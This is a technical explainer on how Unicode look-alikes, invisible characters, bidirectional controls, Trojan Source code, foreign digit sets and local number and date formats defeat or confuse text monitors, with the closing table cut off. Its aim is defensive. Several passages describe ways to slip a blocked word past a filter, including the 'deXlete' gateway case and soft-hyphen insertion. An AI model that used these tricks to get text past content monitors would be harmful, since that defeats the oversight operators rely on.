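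To grade the mixed "Сirсlе", the program ignores the letters whose script sets contain Latin, leaving the Cyrillic ones. These do not fit Japanese, Korean or Chinese, so the string fails level 3. Level 4 excludes Cyrillic, so the string gets level 5.

The scale doesn't measure intent. The all-Cyrillic look-alike has a stricter grade than a Japanese T-shirt, and the mixed "Сirсlе" has the same grade as a toy shop's logo. Hadley and Pournader treat the data as one factor among several and suggest mild responses. When someone registers a name with questionable characters, the service can refuse it but allow an appeal. An email program can underline a suspicious address with a wavy line.

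### From usernames to running text

The standard deals with identifiers, which are strings that refer to one particular thing, such as usernames and web addresses. A service can ask a new user to pick another name, and most people will never need Gothic letters in theirs. Hadley and Pournader state that excluding a character from identifiers does not affect its use in ordinary text. A monitor that applies these rules to messages therefore uses them for a purpose the editors did not have in mind, and several of the rules give poor results.

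The restriction levels do not work on whole sentences, because the general profile does not include the space. Nearly every sentence, including "Meet me in Paris", would be Unrestricted. Splitting the message into words solves this problem, but ordinary words can also mix scripts. Russian writers put Latin abbreviations into compounds such as IT-компания ("IT company"), and scientists write β-carotene. Both words are at level 5. Many of the biomedical abstracts that Czuma sampled contain Greek letters, so a monitor that flagged every mixture of Greek and Latin would produce many false alarms on such text.

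One refinement is to flag a mixed word only if the foreign letter resembles a letter of the expected script. The Python library confusable_homoglyphs does this. According to its Debian manual page, when the expected script is Latin, "AlloΓ" is acceptable because Γ does not resemble a Latin letter, while "Alloρ" is dangerous because ρ resembles p. This check avoids flagging some scientific terms, but it still flags "ρ-meson".

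Some people also choose look-alikes for decoration. Di Cristofaro describes homoglyphs as widespread on social media, where people and brands use the design of letters to help build an identity. A look-alike in a post is therefore weaker evidence of deception than one in a bank's web address.

Whole-script confusables are even harder to separate from normal writing. Under the standard's test, a single-script string has one if another single-script string has the same skeleton but shares no script with it. Hadley and Pournader warn that this test will probably flag many legitimate words, because the table links so many Latin and Cyrillic letters. For example, the Russian word сор ("litter") has the same skeleton as the English word "cop", so an operator who lists "cop" and compares skeletons would also flag Russian messages containing сор.

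Context can help identify suspicious look-alikes. Hadley and Pournader consider it appropriate for "circle" to appear in Latin letters before .com, and for the Cyrillic version to appear before .рф, the Cyrillic ending for Russian web addresses. A browser might warn the user if someone swapped the endings. This rule has exceptions, because a name and its ending can legitimately be in different scripts. A text monitor could use the neighbouring words in the same way. An all-Cyrillic "ѕсоре" is suspicious in the middle of an English sentence but might be harmless in a Macedonian one. A message of one or two words doesn't provide this context.

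The standard also mentions an optional check against CLDR, which lists the letters each language uses. A string passes if at least one language uses all its characters. This would probably catch СігсӀе, because Ukrainian uses і but not Ӏ, and Chechen uses Ӏ but not і. It would not catch ѕсоре, because all five letters are in the Macedonian alphabet.

### Comparing skeletons without replacing the text

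Hadley and Pournader say programs can compare the skeletons of identifiers but "should definitely not" use them as a normalization of identifiers. They add that a skeleton is unsuitable for display because it can be a jumble of different scripts. A developer who converts every message to its skeleton and passes the result to the monitor's existing rules would be normalizing messages in the way they reject for identifiers.

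Converting messages to skeletons would also break a pattern-based monitor. The skeleton of PARIS is PARlS, with a small l, which no longer matches the list entry PARIS, so the operator has to compute skeletons for the list as well. That does not fix rules for numbers, because the table maps 0 to capital O and 1 to small l. The year 2010 becomes 2OlO, and a regular expression that looks for four digits no longer matches it.

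Skeletons preserve letter case, so PARIS and paris have different skeletons. A monitor that ignores case therefore has to combine the skeleton with case folding, and the order affects the result. For example, "Iist" with a capital I looks like "list" in many fonts, and its skeleton is "list". If the monitor folds case first, it gets "iist", whose skeleton is also "iist", and misses the match. Wood reports in *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two* that the developers of Ergo, a chat server, compute the skeleton first for this reason. They also removed the entry that maps m to rn because it caused too many false alarms. In running text, this entry would make "burn" match a list entry for "bum".

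### Thirty-one characters with two answers

*Visually confusable characters (5)*, a 2014 mailing-list message, points out that NFC was never meant to merge look-alikes. The table in UTS #39 records judgements about which characters look alike, and for some characters these differ from NFKC's result.

Wood compared Unicode's confusables list with NFKC normalization, using data for Unicode 16.0. His program extracted the entries that map a single character to a Latin letter or digit, about 1,400 in all. NFKC already converts 766 of these characters to usable plain characters. It does not turn another 605, such as Cyrillic а, into plain letters or digits. The remaining 31 map to one Latin letter or digit in the confusables list and to a different one under NFKC.

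| Characters | Number | Prototype in the table | Result of NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long s (ſ) | 1 | f | s |
| Styled capital I, such as 𝐈 | 16 | l | I |
| Styled zero, such as 𝟎 | 7 | O | 0 |
| Styled one, such as 𝟏 | 7 | l | 1 |

Long s is an old form of s that printers still used in the 18th century, when "Congress" appeared as "Congreſs". The table maps it to f because it looks like f, while NFKC maps it to s because that is the letter it represents. Similarly, the bold 𝐈 is a mathematical capital I, but in many fonts a reader could mistake it for a small l. Wood first called the 31 entries in the table wrong, but later withdrew this and called them correct visual judgements.

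The disagreement matters less if a monitor applies NFKC and then computes a full skeleton. Plain I, 0 and 1 also have entries in the table, so 30 of the 31 characters, all except long s, reach the same skeleton with or without the NFKC step.

| Input | Skeleton of the original | After NFKC | Skeleton after NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 𝐈ist | list | Iist | list |
| 𝟏𝟎 | lO | 10 | lO |
| teſt | teft | test | test |

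Lowercasing text after NFKC but before computing the skeleton brings the problem back for capital I. NFKC turns 𝐈ist into Iist, and lowercasing turns that into iist, which no longer matches "list".

Wood also surveyed software and found none that applies NFKC in the look-alike lookup. The ICU library and the Chromium browser follow the standard and use NFD. The Rust compiler uses NFC, because mathematicians want to use two forms of the letter pi as separate names, and NFKC would merge them. The Python library confusable_homoglyphs does not normalize. All four therefore treat long s as an f.

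Wood argues that the choice does not let a spoof through, using the username ſteve as his example. NFKC turns it into steve, which the service can recognize as taken. Without NFKC, the service finds the long s in the table of look-alikes and rejects the name. This is true of a service that rejects every name with a listed character. But a service that compares skeletons turns ſteve into fteve, finds no such user and accepts the name, as Wood notes when he discusses collisions. A text monitor with a word list works like the second service, since it cannot reject a message merely because one letter resembles another.

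A monitor needs to check both the NFKC form and the skeleton of a message, because each can miss a word that the other reveals. A reader who knows the old letter ſ reads "teſt" as "test", which matches the NFKC form but not the skeleton. Most readers see "ſree" as "free", which matches the skeleton, but NFKC produces "sree". Running one step after the other does not help, because once NFKC has changed ſ to s, the resemblance to f is gone.

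The monitor can instead make two copies of the original message. It normalizes one with NFKC and searches it for listed words and number patterns, which depend on what the characters mean. It computes the skeleton of the other and compares it with the skeletons of the listed words, to catch text that looks like a listed word. A match in either copy is a reason to examine the message. The skeleton comparison adds its own false alarms, including "burn" and сор.

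Wood reported the 31 conflicts to the Unicode Consortium and writes that it accepted them into its public review issue 540. According to the Consortium's *Other Feedback for UTC #187*, however, this issue collected comments that did not belong under another heading. An entry there means that the Consortium received the report, not that it endorsed it.

### Look-alikes missing from the table

The table also has gaps. *Response to PRI 451*, a 2022 submission to the Unicode Consortium, compared it with rules from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. For those rules, panels of local experts and users had decided which characters were too similar to allow in competing names. The submission lists pairs that the panels had ruled out mainly because they look alike but that were missing from the table.

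In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, Wood used a program to search for gaps in the confusables.txt table. He took 23,317 letters and numerals missing from it, leaving out Chinese and Korean characters. His computer had fonts for 12,555 of them. The program drew each of these characters and compared the pictures with those of a to z and 0 to 9, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. It found 793 pairs that scored at least 0.7.

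Nearly half of the 793 characters resemble l, i or j, because a simple vertical stroke occurs in many unrelated scripts. Others have more complicated shapes, such as a Gothic letter that resembles x and a letter of the West African N'Ko script that resembles b. A later scan, *28 CJK and Hangul characters look like Latin letters*, covered the Chinese and Korean characters that the first had skipped.

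The figure of 793 calls for some caution, because two thirds of the pairs scored between 0.7 and 0.8 and only 21 reached 0.95. Wood reported in *When shape similarity lies* that his program had scaled the characters to the same size before comparing them, so some pairs scored well even though one character is eight times as wide as the other in running text. NFKC converts at least one of the 793, a mathematical m, to a plain letter. A reader whose device has no Gothic font will see an empty box instead of a Gothic look-alike.

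Wood calls the 793 a sixteenfold increase because only 49 of 1,418 pairs already in the table scored 0.7 or more by the same method. So few high scores could equally mean that the score is a poor guide to what the table's compilers judged confusable. The Unicode Consortium's *Security Issues FAQ* also notes that spoofing needs only a rough resemblance, such as the digit 1 in place of the letter l. The scan is best treated as a list of candidates for people to check.

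Wood claims the gaps exist because the table comes from Unicode's decompositions and not from how characters look. Hadley and Pournader's account of the font searches contradicts this. They attribute the gaps to the compilers' focus on characters allowed in identifiers. They also acknowledge that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia need special attention.

Sequences of characters are another weak area. In *"oy" is ѹ*, named after a Cyrillic letter that looks like the Latin letters o and y, Wood counts 2,103 multi-character entries in the table, all chosen by hand. He searched for more using the outlines of letters in fonts and reports 571,753 pairs. His claim that no existing system checks sequences is too strong, because a skeleton handles those in the table, as "modem" and "modern" show.

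The table also cannot link two sequences, because each entry links one code point to another code point or to a sequence. Hadley and Pournader give the example of the Tamil word shri, which writers can spell with either of two first letters. The letters normally look quite distinct, but on some very common platforms the two spellings look exactly the same. Their skeletons differ, so a monitor that lists only one spelling misses the other.

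The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026) record an April decision to add two similar Arabic characters to the table for version 18. Several pairs of Chinese characters have to wait for a later version.

No version of the table can be right for every screen, because fonts differ. Whisper, a company that publishes a data set of look-alikes, took candidate pairs from the table and drew them with the fonts of three browser environments. It found 2,402 pairs that looked alike in at least one environment, but only 400 that looked alike in all three. A substituted letter can therefore be convincing on one person's laptop and obviously wrong on another's, and a monitor's operator rarely knows which fonts the reader has.

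## Invisible characters and text direction

A correctly spelled word can fail to match a monitor's list if it contains an invisible Unicode character. Suppose a message contains PARIS with a soft hyphen (U+00AD) between the A and the R. The soft hyphen marks a place where software may split the word at the end of a line, and it is normally invisible elsewhere. A reader sees PARIS, but the monitor receives six code points and the list entry has five, so an exact comparison fails. The writer may not know the soft hyphen is there, because they could have copied it from a web page along with the word.

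### Default-ignorable characters

Most invisible characters have a Unicode property called Default_Ignorable_Code_Point. Software that does not support a character with this property should draw nothing, because the character has no visible shape of its own even where it is supported. By contrast, a device with no font for a Hindi letter should draw an empty box so that the reader knows something is missing. The Unicode Consortium also gives the property to some code points it has reserved for future invisible characters.

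These characters have several purposes.

| Group | Examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Joiners | Zero width non-joiner (U+200C), zero width joiner (U+200D) | Separate or connect neighbouring letters; combine emoji |
| Break controls | Soft hyphen (U+00AD), zero width space (U+200B) | Allow a line break; mark word boundaries in Thai, Khmer and other scripts written without spaces |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00 to U+FE0F | Choose a variant of the preceding character, such as the emoji form of # |
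| Tag characters | Language tag (U+E0001) | Originally, label the language of a text; now, form the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales |
| Direction controls | Right-to-left mark (U+200F), left-to-right isolate (U+2066) | Put mixed Hebrew and English, for example, in the right order on screen |

*Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's Unicode Standard, describes how variation selectors can preserve a distinction that normalization would erase. Every normalization form replaces certain Chinese characters with a more common form, so Unicode has 1,002 variation sequences to keep those characters distinct. If a program removes the selectors, the distinction is lost.

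The word "ignorable" refers to display, but the Unicode Consortium also advises search software to ignore most of these characters, because users do not expect them to affect a match. It also says that no exact list can suit every search. Unicode defines an operation, NFKC_Casefold, that combines NFKC, case folding and the removal of all default-ignorable characters. Applying it makes the PARIS that contains a soft hyphen match the list entry.

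Removing default-ignorable characters leaves some invisible characters in place, such as the line separator (U+2028), which counts as white space. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Unicode Technical Standard #55, 2024) gives an example in C where the screen shows a comment on one line and a safety check on the next, with a line separator between them. The C compiler does not treat that character as the end of a line, so it treats the check as part of the comment and skips it. A monitor that searches text line by line can likewise split the text into different lines from those the reader sees on screen.

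### Words that need a joiner

NFKC_Casefold suits an English word list, but it removes characters that other languages need for correct spelling. One of these, the non-joiner, stops two letters from connecting without adding a space between them. Persian needs it because it uses the Arabic script, in which most letters connect to the next one. Hadley and Pournader cite نامه‌ای, which means "a letter" (the mailed kind) and has a non-joiner before its last two characters. Without the non-joiner, the word becomes نامهای, "names of".

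In another Persian example, from the Unicode Consortium, the word for "update", به‌روز, contains a non-joiner, and removing it leaves بهروز, the man's name Behrooz. If a company's monitor removes non-joiners before searching outgoing email for customers' names, it could flag an ordinary Persian message about a software update.

In the scripts of Malayalam and Sinhala, spoken in southern India and Sri Lanka, each consonant letter includes a vowel. A sign called a virama removes the vowel, and the consonant may then merge with the next one into a combined shape. In the Malayalam word for "eyewitness", a k must stay separate from the s that follows it, so writers put a non-joiner after the virama. Hadley and Pournader call the form without the non-joiner incorrect.

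Sinhala needs the other joiner, U+200D, to write the name of Sri Lanka. It comes after the virama in "Sri" and makes the consonants merge. According to Hadley and Pournader, the name is still legible without the space, but removing the joiner changes the shape of "Sri" completely and makes the result unacceptable to readers.

The Unicode Standard gives mixed advice on joiners. Its chapter on implementation says that they are not intended to represent differences in meaning, which the Persian examples contradict. *Special Areas and Format Characters* recommends that searches and spell-checkers normally filter joiners out, but also warns against "blind filtering", especially in Indian scripts. Following that warning is safer for a monitor that handles many languages. As with NFKC, the monitor can remove joiners from a copy used only for matching and pass on the original.

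### Where the standard permits joiners

An application that accepts joiners in usernames can limit them to places where they usually make a visible difference. Hadley and Pournader define three such contexts:

- A non-joiner may stand between two letters that would otherwise connect. The first must be a letter that connects to the one after it, and the second must be a letter that connects to the one before it. The Persian word for "a letter" meets this condition.
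- A non-joiner may follow a consonant and a virama if another letter comes next, as in the Malayalam word for "eyewitness".
- A joiner may follow a consonant and a virama unless the next character is a vowel sign, as in the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka.

The full rules also allow for accents and other marks in some positions. They exclude a non-joiner after the V in "Version", because Latin letters do not normally connect. They also exclude one between the last two letters of the Persian word for "update", because the first of the two never connects to the letter after it. The Unicode Consortium notes that a programmer whose Persian keyboard has a non-joiner key could type either by accident. A misplaced non-joiner is therefore weak evidence of deception.

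These checks take little time, because joiners are rare and the program needs to run the checks only when it finds one. But the rules are for identifiers, and a monitor that applied them to messages would flag ordinary emoji. The face with spiral eyes emoji contains a joiner and no virama, so it fails all three tests. Language teachers also use joiners to show the connected form of a single Arabic letter, a use that Hadley and Pournader deliberately exclude from the scope of their rules.

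The rules also allow some joiners that have no visible effect. Tamil, another language of southern India and Sri Lanka, needs a joiner in only one case, but it has a virama, so the rules permit joiners after many consonants. Most of the permitted sequences look the same with or without the joiner. Hadley and Pournader suggest that an application could allow the one necessary Tamil sequence and prohibit the rest.

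Malayalam would need a longer list. The Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update Unicode Technical Report #36* (2014), a draft of a security report the Consortium no longer maintains, estimates that a non-joiner makes a visible difference in about half of the possible pairs of Malayalam consonants. It proposes a table of valid pairs for each script. A monitor that only needs to match listed words can do without these tables by comparing skeletons, which contain no joiners, but it will then treat the Persian words for "names of" and "a letter" as the same.

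### Logical order and display order

Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, but numbers and English words within them run from left to right. Unicode stores all text in logical order, which is essentially the order in which people type and read it. Display software then places each character on screen by following the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm, whose specification the Unicode Consortium (2026) updated for Unicode 18.

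The algorithm gives each character a level. Text at even levels runs from left to right, and text at odd levels runs from right to left. Suppose an English message contains "bus", the Hebrew name of the city Haifa (חיפה) and the number 12, in that order.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored character | b | u | s | space | ח | י | פ | ה | space | 1 | 2 |
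| Level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Shown, from the left | b | u | s | space | 1 | 2 | space | ה | פ | י | ח |

The English letters have level 0 and the Hebrew letters level 1. The number comes after a Hebrew word, so the algorithm treats it as left-to-right text inside right-to-left text and gives it level 2. The space before the number takes level 1 from its surroundings.

The program then reverses the characters in stages, starting with the two digits, which have the highest level. Next it reverses everything at level 1 or above, which restores the order of the digits and moves them to the left of the Hebrew word. The screen therefore shows 12 right after "bus", while the stored text has Haifa between them. A search pattern for "bus 12" does not match the stored text, even though the message contains no invisible characters and the writer did nothing unusual.

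A direction control can correct the display. If the writer's software inserts a left-to-right mark (U+200E) after the Hebrew word, the number takes level 0 and appears at the end. The invisible mark affects its neighbours as an English letter would. If a monitor removed the mark from the delivered message, the number would move back to the wrong place.

Other direction controls affect longer stretches of text. An embedding marks a passage, such as an English quotation in an Arabic sentence, as left-to-right or right-to-left. An isolate does the same but keeps the passage from affecting the order of the text around it. The Unicode Consortium added isolates in Unicode 6.3 because embeddings affected the surrounding text too strongly. An override forces every character in a passage to run in one direction, which can be useful for part numbers that mix Hebrew letters, English letters and digits.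 For security reasons, the Consortium advises people to avoid overrides wherever possible.

Embeddings, isolates and overrides each need a second character to end their effect. If a program deletes only that character, the effect can continue to the end of the paragraph. Cutting and pasting can also separate a pair, so an unpaired control may be accidental.

The Unicode Consortium states that direction controls should not affect comparisons of text. A monitor can therefore ignore them in its matching copy with less risk than ignoring joiners, because they are not part of a word's spelling. But an override can make the reader see letters in a different order from the stored one, and the monitor can miss the displayed text unless it also computes the display order and searches that. For web addresses, the Consortium suggests a stricter test in its 2014 draft, which is to convert the text to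 display order and back again and treat it as ambiguous if the result differs from the original. It warns that the test produces false positives and recommends asking the user to confirm.

### Trojan Source and the guidance for source code

In November 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge described Trojan Source, an attack on software review. They showed that direction controls in comments and quoted text could make source code appear in a different order from the one the compiler processes. A reviewer could then approve code that did something other than what it appeared to do.

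The Unicode Consortium set up a group on source code in the same year, and the group published its first draft in late 2022 (Honermann, 2022, *Seeking comments on a newly proposed Unicode TS*). The draft became Technical Standard #55. One of its examples is a line of C++ that appears to print "0 errors" when a program has found none. The line prints this only when there are errors, because text that looks empty contains a right-to-left mark.

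Banning direction controls would prevent this example but not all such errors. The Unicode Consortium also shows a loop that seems to go through the Hebrew alphabet from its first letter, alef, to its last, tav. The range is stored as tav to alef, which the programming language treats as empty, so the loop never runs. The Hebrew letters cause this reversal without any invisible characters.

The standard therefore recommends that code editors divide each line into units, such as names, numbers, comments and quoted text, and display these units in a fixed order. Editors should apply the bidirectional algorithm only within each unit, so that a Hebrew comment remains readable but cannot move the code next to it. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code has largely followed this approach since version 1.66.

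Code also appears in emails and other places that display it without accounting for its structure. For these, the standard recommends a tool that removes unnecessary direction marks and inserts the ones needed for correct display. To guard against deception, a project can require all its code to go through this tool. The standard also suggests a warning when the effect of a direction control extends beyond one unit, but its guidance is not to prohibit the controls themselves.

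An ordinary message has no such units, but the same principle applies to an email header, which has a sender's name next to an address. Hadley and Pournader allow the three simple direction marks in the name but not embeddings, overrides or isolates. They also suggest that the email program put its own isolates around the name and each part of the address, since even a name with no controls could otherwise reorder the characters beside it.

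### Deleting a character after the check

Removing an invisible character can be dangerous if it happens after a security check. In its 2014 draft, the Unicode Consortium describes a gateway that blocks the word "delete" because it has a special meaning inside the system. The gateway receives "deXlete", where X stands for a noncharacter, one of 66 code points that Unicode reserves for programs' internal use. This string does not match "delete", so the gateway lets it through. A later program silently removes the X, which leaves the blocked word inside the system.

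Some versions of the Unicode Standard before 5.2 allowed programs to delete noncharacters even when the programs were presented as preserving a text's meaning. A program could therefore create the forbidden word while following the standard. The Unicode Consortium repeats the warning in the current standard and recommends replacing a noncharacter with the replacement character, � (U+FFFD), so that the problem stays visible and the letters on either side do not join.

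The same hazard applies to any character that a later program removes, including soft hyphens and joiners. As with normalization, the monitor has to check the text in the form it will have after later programs process it.

The order of removal and normalization also matters because of the combining grapheme joiner (U+034F), an invisible character that stops normalization from reordering the marks on either side of it. Some Hebrew texts need it for their vowel signs. If a monitor normalizes a word and then removes this character, the marks can be left in an order that normalization would have changed. The word then won't match a normalized list entry until the monitor normalizes it again.

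### Deleting, replacing, rejecting or displaying

No single response works for every invisible character, because each one fails in a different way.

| Response | Benefit | Main cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Listed words match again | Changes words in Persian and other languages; can create a forbidden string after the check | A temporary copy for matching |
| Replace with � | Keeps the neighbouring letters apart and leaves a visible trace | Puts a symbol inside correctly spelled words | Noncharacters and damaged text |
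| Reject | Leaves no altered text for later programs | Blocks writers who need the character or copied it unknowingly | Usernames and web addresses |
| Display a marker | Lets a person see the character | Does not help an automated reader | Moderators' and reviewers' screens |

For identifiers, the choice between deleting and rejecting a character depends on how often people type or paste it. The Unicode Consortium notes in its draft that Hindi and Arabic text often contains joiners, so a browser that refused them would reject many correctly copied addresses. Deleting the joiners is more convenient for these users. The Consortium suggests rejecting characters that almost no one needs. A program that both converts text with NFKC and rejects characters should convert first, since the conversion can produce invalid characters. For example, NFKC turns a free-standing Greek accent into a space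 and a combining accent, and spaces are not valid in web addresses.

A marker that shows where an invisible character is must not cancel the character's effect. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of an Arabic sentence that contains two direction controls and reads "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google". If an editor replaces the controls with markers and ignores their effect, the sentence appears to read "Google is a subsidiary of YouTube". A moderator using such an editor could misjudge a harmless message.

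The Consortium suggests marking a non-joiner with a thin vertical bar that takes up no space, and preferably leaving it unmarked where it has its expected effect. Persian text would then look normal, while a non-joiner in the middle of an English word would stand out. This helps human reviewers, but invisible text can also reach a language model without anyone seeing it, so a chatbot's operator also needs to check the code points automatically.

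## Number formats, dates and identity numbers

A monitor can misread a number that contains no look-alikes or invisible characters. If an Indian customer writes १,२५,००० in a message about a payment, the monitor has to recognize the characters as digits, work out their value (125,000) and determine what the number denotes, which could be a price, a population or part of an account number. The monitor can fail at any one of these tasks. Recognizing digits requires only a lookup table, but reading the value requires knowledge of local formats, and what the number denotes often depends on the words around it.

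### Digits in other scripts and the pattern \d

Unicode has separate digits 0 to 9 for dozens of scripts, including Arabic, Devanagari, Bengali and Thai, and classifies them all as decimal digits, like the Western digits. The ten digits of a set have consecutive code points, starting with zero, so a program can find a digit's value by subtracting the code point of the set's zero from the digit's own. Devanagari zero is U+0966 and ५ is U+096B, so ५ has the value 5. The Arabic script has two sets, one for Arabic (٠ to ٩) and one for Persian and Urdu (۰ to ۹), and most of their digits look the same.

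In a regular expression, \d matches any digit, but which characters count as digits depends on the programming language. The Unicode Consortium recommends that \d match every decimal digit. It also gives a narrower definition, 0 to 9 only, for programs that must comply with POSIX. POSIX, an older standard for Unix-like systems, allows at most 20 digit characters.

Python uses the wide definition for ordinary text. According to the Python documentation, \d covers only 0 to 9 if the program searches raw bytes or the programmer sets the ASCII flag. Microsoft's *Character classes in regular expressions* gives the wide definition for .NET, the company's programming platform. JavaScript and Java use the narrow definition, according to MDN's *Character class escape* and Dev.java's *Predefined Character Classes*. Regular-Expressions.info's *Shorthand Character Classes* gives the narrow definition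 for PCRE and RE2, two pattern-matching libraries.

An operator who moves a rule from Python to Java may therefore not notice that it has stopped matching numbers written in Hindi or Arabic digits. The rule produces no error and still passes every test that uses Western digits.

One rule can also combine both definitions of a digit. For example, a rule for five-digit numbers might require a character from 1 to 9 followed by four matches of \d. In Python, this rule matches 12500 and even 1२५००, but not १२५००, because the range 1 to 9 covers only Western digits. The operator can avoid these differences by normalizing the monitor's matching copy and then converting all its decimal digits to Western ones before applying any rule.

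### Numbers that mix digit sets

Some digits look like a digit with a different value in another script. The Bengali digit four, ৪, resembles a Western 8. If someone writes 1৪0, an English reader sees 180, but a program that converts each digit by its Unicode value gets 140.

Hadley and Pournader's security standard for Unicode includes a test for strings that mix digits from different number systems. The test looks up the zero character in each digit's set, and if these zeros differ, the string mixes systems.

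| Character | Value | Zero of its set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | U+0030 |
| ৪ | 4 | U+09E6 |
| 0 | 0 | U+0030 |

The string 1৪0 fails the test because its digits come from two sets with different zeros. But ৪০০, which is 400 in Bengali digits, uses only one set and passes, even though an English reader could take it for 800. That result is correct if a Bengali shop is quoting a price. Because the test detects mixed digit sets and does not flag unfamiliar digits, it does not help a monitor whose rules cover only 0 to 9. Such a monitor finds no number in ১২,৫০০ (12,500), which also passes the mixed-number test.

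Like the script tests, this test was designed for identifiers. In a message, the monitor has to apply it to each number separately, because a Hindi writer may use Devanagari digits for a date and Western digits for a phone number. A mixture of the two Arabic digit sets is weak evidence of deception. The digit one looks the same in both, so someone who pastes part of a number from an Arabic page into a Persian message may not notice a difference.

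### Chinese numerals and number words

Chinese writers often use Western digits, but Chinese also has its own numerals, such as 一, 二 and 三 for 1, 2 and 3. Unicode classifies these as letters, so neither definition of \d covers them, and the mixed-number test ignores them.

A digit-by-digit conversion would not be enough anyway, because Chinese numerals usually include characters for ten (十), a hundred (百), a thousand (千) and ten thousand (万). Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, a study of how language models handle unfamiliar numbers, use the example 三百八十二万六千九百九十五. A program can read it in four steps:

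1. The part before 万 is 3 × 100 + 8 × 10 + 2 = 382.
2. The character 万 multiplies this by 10,000, which gives 3,820,000.
3. The part after 万 is 6 × 1,000 + 9 × 100 + 9 × 10 + 5 = 6,995.
4. The sum is 3,826,995.

A simpler program could convert the seven digits and drop the other characters. It would get the right answer here, but only because none of the number's digits is zero. The same program would turn 12,500, written 一万二千五百, into 125. Years are different because Chinese writers usually write them digit by digit, as in 二〇二六 for 2026.

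Number words also combine with Western digits. In Chinese, 1.25万 means 12,500, and in Indian English, "1.25 lakh" means 125,000. A rule that parses only the digits returns 1.25 in both cases.

### A rule for payments above 10,000

Suppose a bank's monitor flags any message that mentions a payment above 10,000. The programmer assumed American formats, so the rule treats a point as the decimal mark and a comma as the thousands separator.

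| Amount as written | Country | Actual value | What the rule finds | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | United States | 12,500 | 12,500 | Yes |
| 12.500 | Germany | 12,500 | 12.5 | No |
| 12,500 | Germany | 12.5 | 12,500 | Yes, wrongly |
| 12 500 | France | 12,500 | 12 and 500 | No |
| 12'500 | Switzerland | 12,500 | 12 and 500 | No |
| 1,25,000 | India | 125,000 | 1 and 25,000 | Yes, with the wrong value |
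| 1,05,000 | India | 105,000 | 1 and 5,000 | No |

Indian writers put the last three digits of a number in one group and the rest in groups of two. The rule requires three digits after each comma, so it skips the 1 in 1,25,000 and matches only 25,000. This is still above the limit, so the bank may not notice the error. But 1,05,000 is read as 5,000, which is below the limit, and gets through.

This is fairly easy to fix, because a number in the Indian format can be read only one way. The programmer can allow two or three digits in every group except the last, which needs three. Once the rule matches the whole string, the program removes the commas and gets the right value.

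By contrast, "12.500" really does have two values, and no pattern can decide between them. A program can still narrow down the cases in which it has to guess:

- If an amount contains both a point and a comma, the last one is the decimal mark, as in 1.250,50.
- If the same mark appears twice or more, it separates groups, as in 1.250.000.
- If an amount has a single mark without exactly three digits after it, the mark is a decimal one, as in 12,5 or 12.50.
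- If a single mark has one to three digits before it and exactly three after it, the amount is usually ambiguous.

The currency can help clarify the ambiguous amounts. Prices in euros rarely have three decimals, so €12.500 almost certainly means 12,500. But the Kuwaiti dinar divides into 1,000 fils, so 12.500 is a normal way to write twelve and a half dinars. The writer's locale is another clue, since CLDR records the usual separators for each locale, but people travel and copy amounts from foreign invoices.

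If the clues do not show which value is meant, the monitor can compute both and flag the message if either is above the limit. This can add false alarms only when the two values fall on different sides of the limit. With a limit of 10,000, "9.500" adds none, because it is below the limit whether it means 9.5 or 9,500.

French typography separates groups of digits with a no-break space, often a narrow one. The white-space pattern \s covers no-break spaces in Python, but Dev.java lists only the ordinary space and five control characters for Java. A rule that uses \s between groups can therefore find a French amount in Python and miss it in Java. Allowing spaces also joins separate numbers, as in "On day 12 500 people paid".

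Arabic has its own separators as well as its own digits. The thousands separator in ١٢٬٥٠٠ (12,500) is U+066C. A Python rule with \d matches all five digits, but if it accepts only an ASCII comma as the separator, it reads 12 and 500 as two separate numbers.

### Dates and calendars

Americans write the month first, so 03/04/2026 means 4 March in the United States but 3 April in Britain and most other countries. The order is ambiguous whenever the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, which is true of 132 days a year, or 36%. Writing the year first, as in 2026-04-03, avoids the problem.

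How much the order of day and month matters depends on the monitor's task. A monitor that only hides birth dates can hide 03/04/2008 without identifying the month, but it will miss 25/04/2008 if its rule accepts only 1 to 12 in the first position. If the monitor has to determine whether a user is under 18, it can recognize the date and still get the age wrong by misreading the order. On 15 March 2026, someone born on 03/04/2008 is 18 by the American reading and 17 by the British one.

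People in Thailand commonly use the Buddhist calendar, whose year number is 543 higher than in the Gregorian calendar, so 03/04/2569 is 3 April 2026. Many date rules accept only years that begin with 19 or 20 and would miss a Thai birth year such as 2530 (1987). The problem is harder to notice with two-digit years, because "69" could mean 2569 (2026) or 1969. A writer may also use Thai digits, as in ๐๓/๐๔/๒๕๖๙. The monitor then has to convert the digits, put the day and month in the right order and subtract 543 from the year.

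Subtraction is enough to convert current Thai dates because the days and months are the same as in the Western calendar. The Iranian calendar has different months and starts its year in March, so 3 April 2026 is the 14th day of the first month of 1405. A monitor needs a full calendar conversion to read such a date, and a software library is safer than a hand-written rule.

### Tests of language models on unfamiliar numbers

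A learned monitor may misread an unfamiliar number even though it does not use \d. Reddy and colleagues tested nine language models on arithmetic, not monitoring, so their results only suggest where such a monitor might fail.

They began with 500 arithmetic problems. They removed 109 with numbers so large that every model failed them in a preliminary test, and another 55 that did not fit all the number formats they wanted to compare. They wrote the remaining 336 problems in 20 numeral scripts besides Western digits. The problems covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with numbers of one to eight digits.

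The large models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. On average, their accuracy on the sums fell by about 66 to 87% when the numbers were not in Western digits. They did much better when they only had to name the script or convert a number to Western digits.

| Model | Naming the script | Converting the number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 89% |
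| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 89% |
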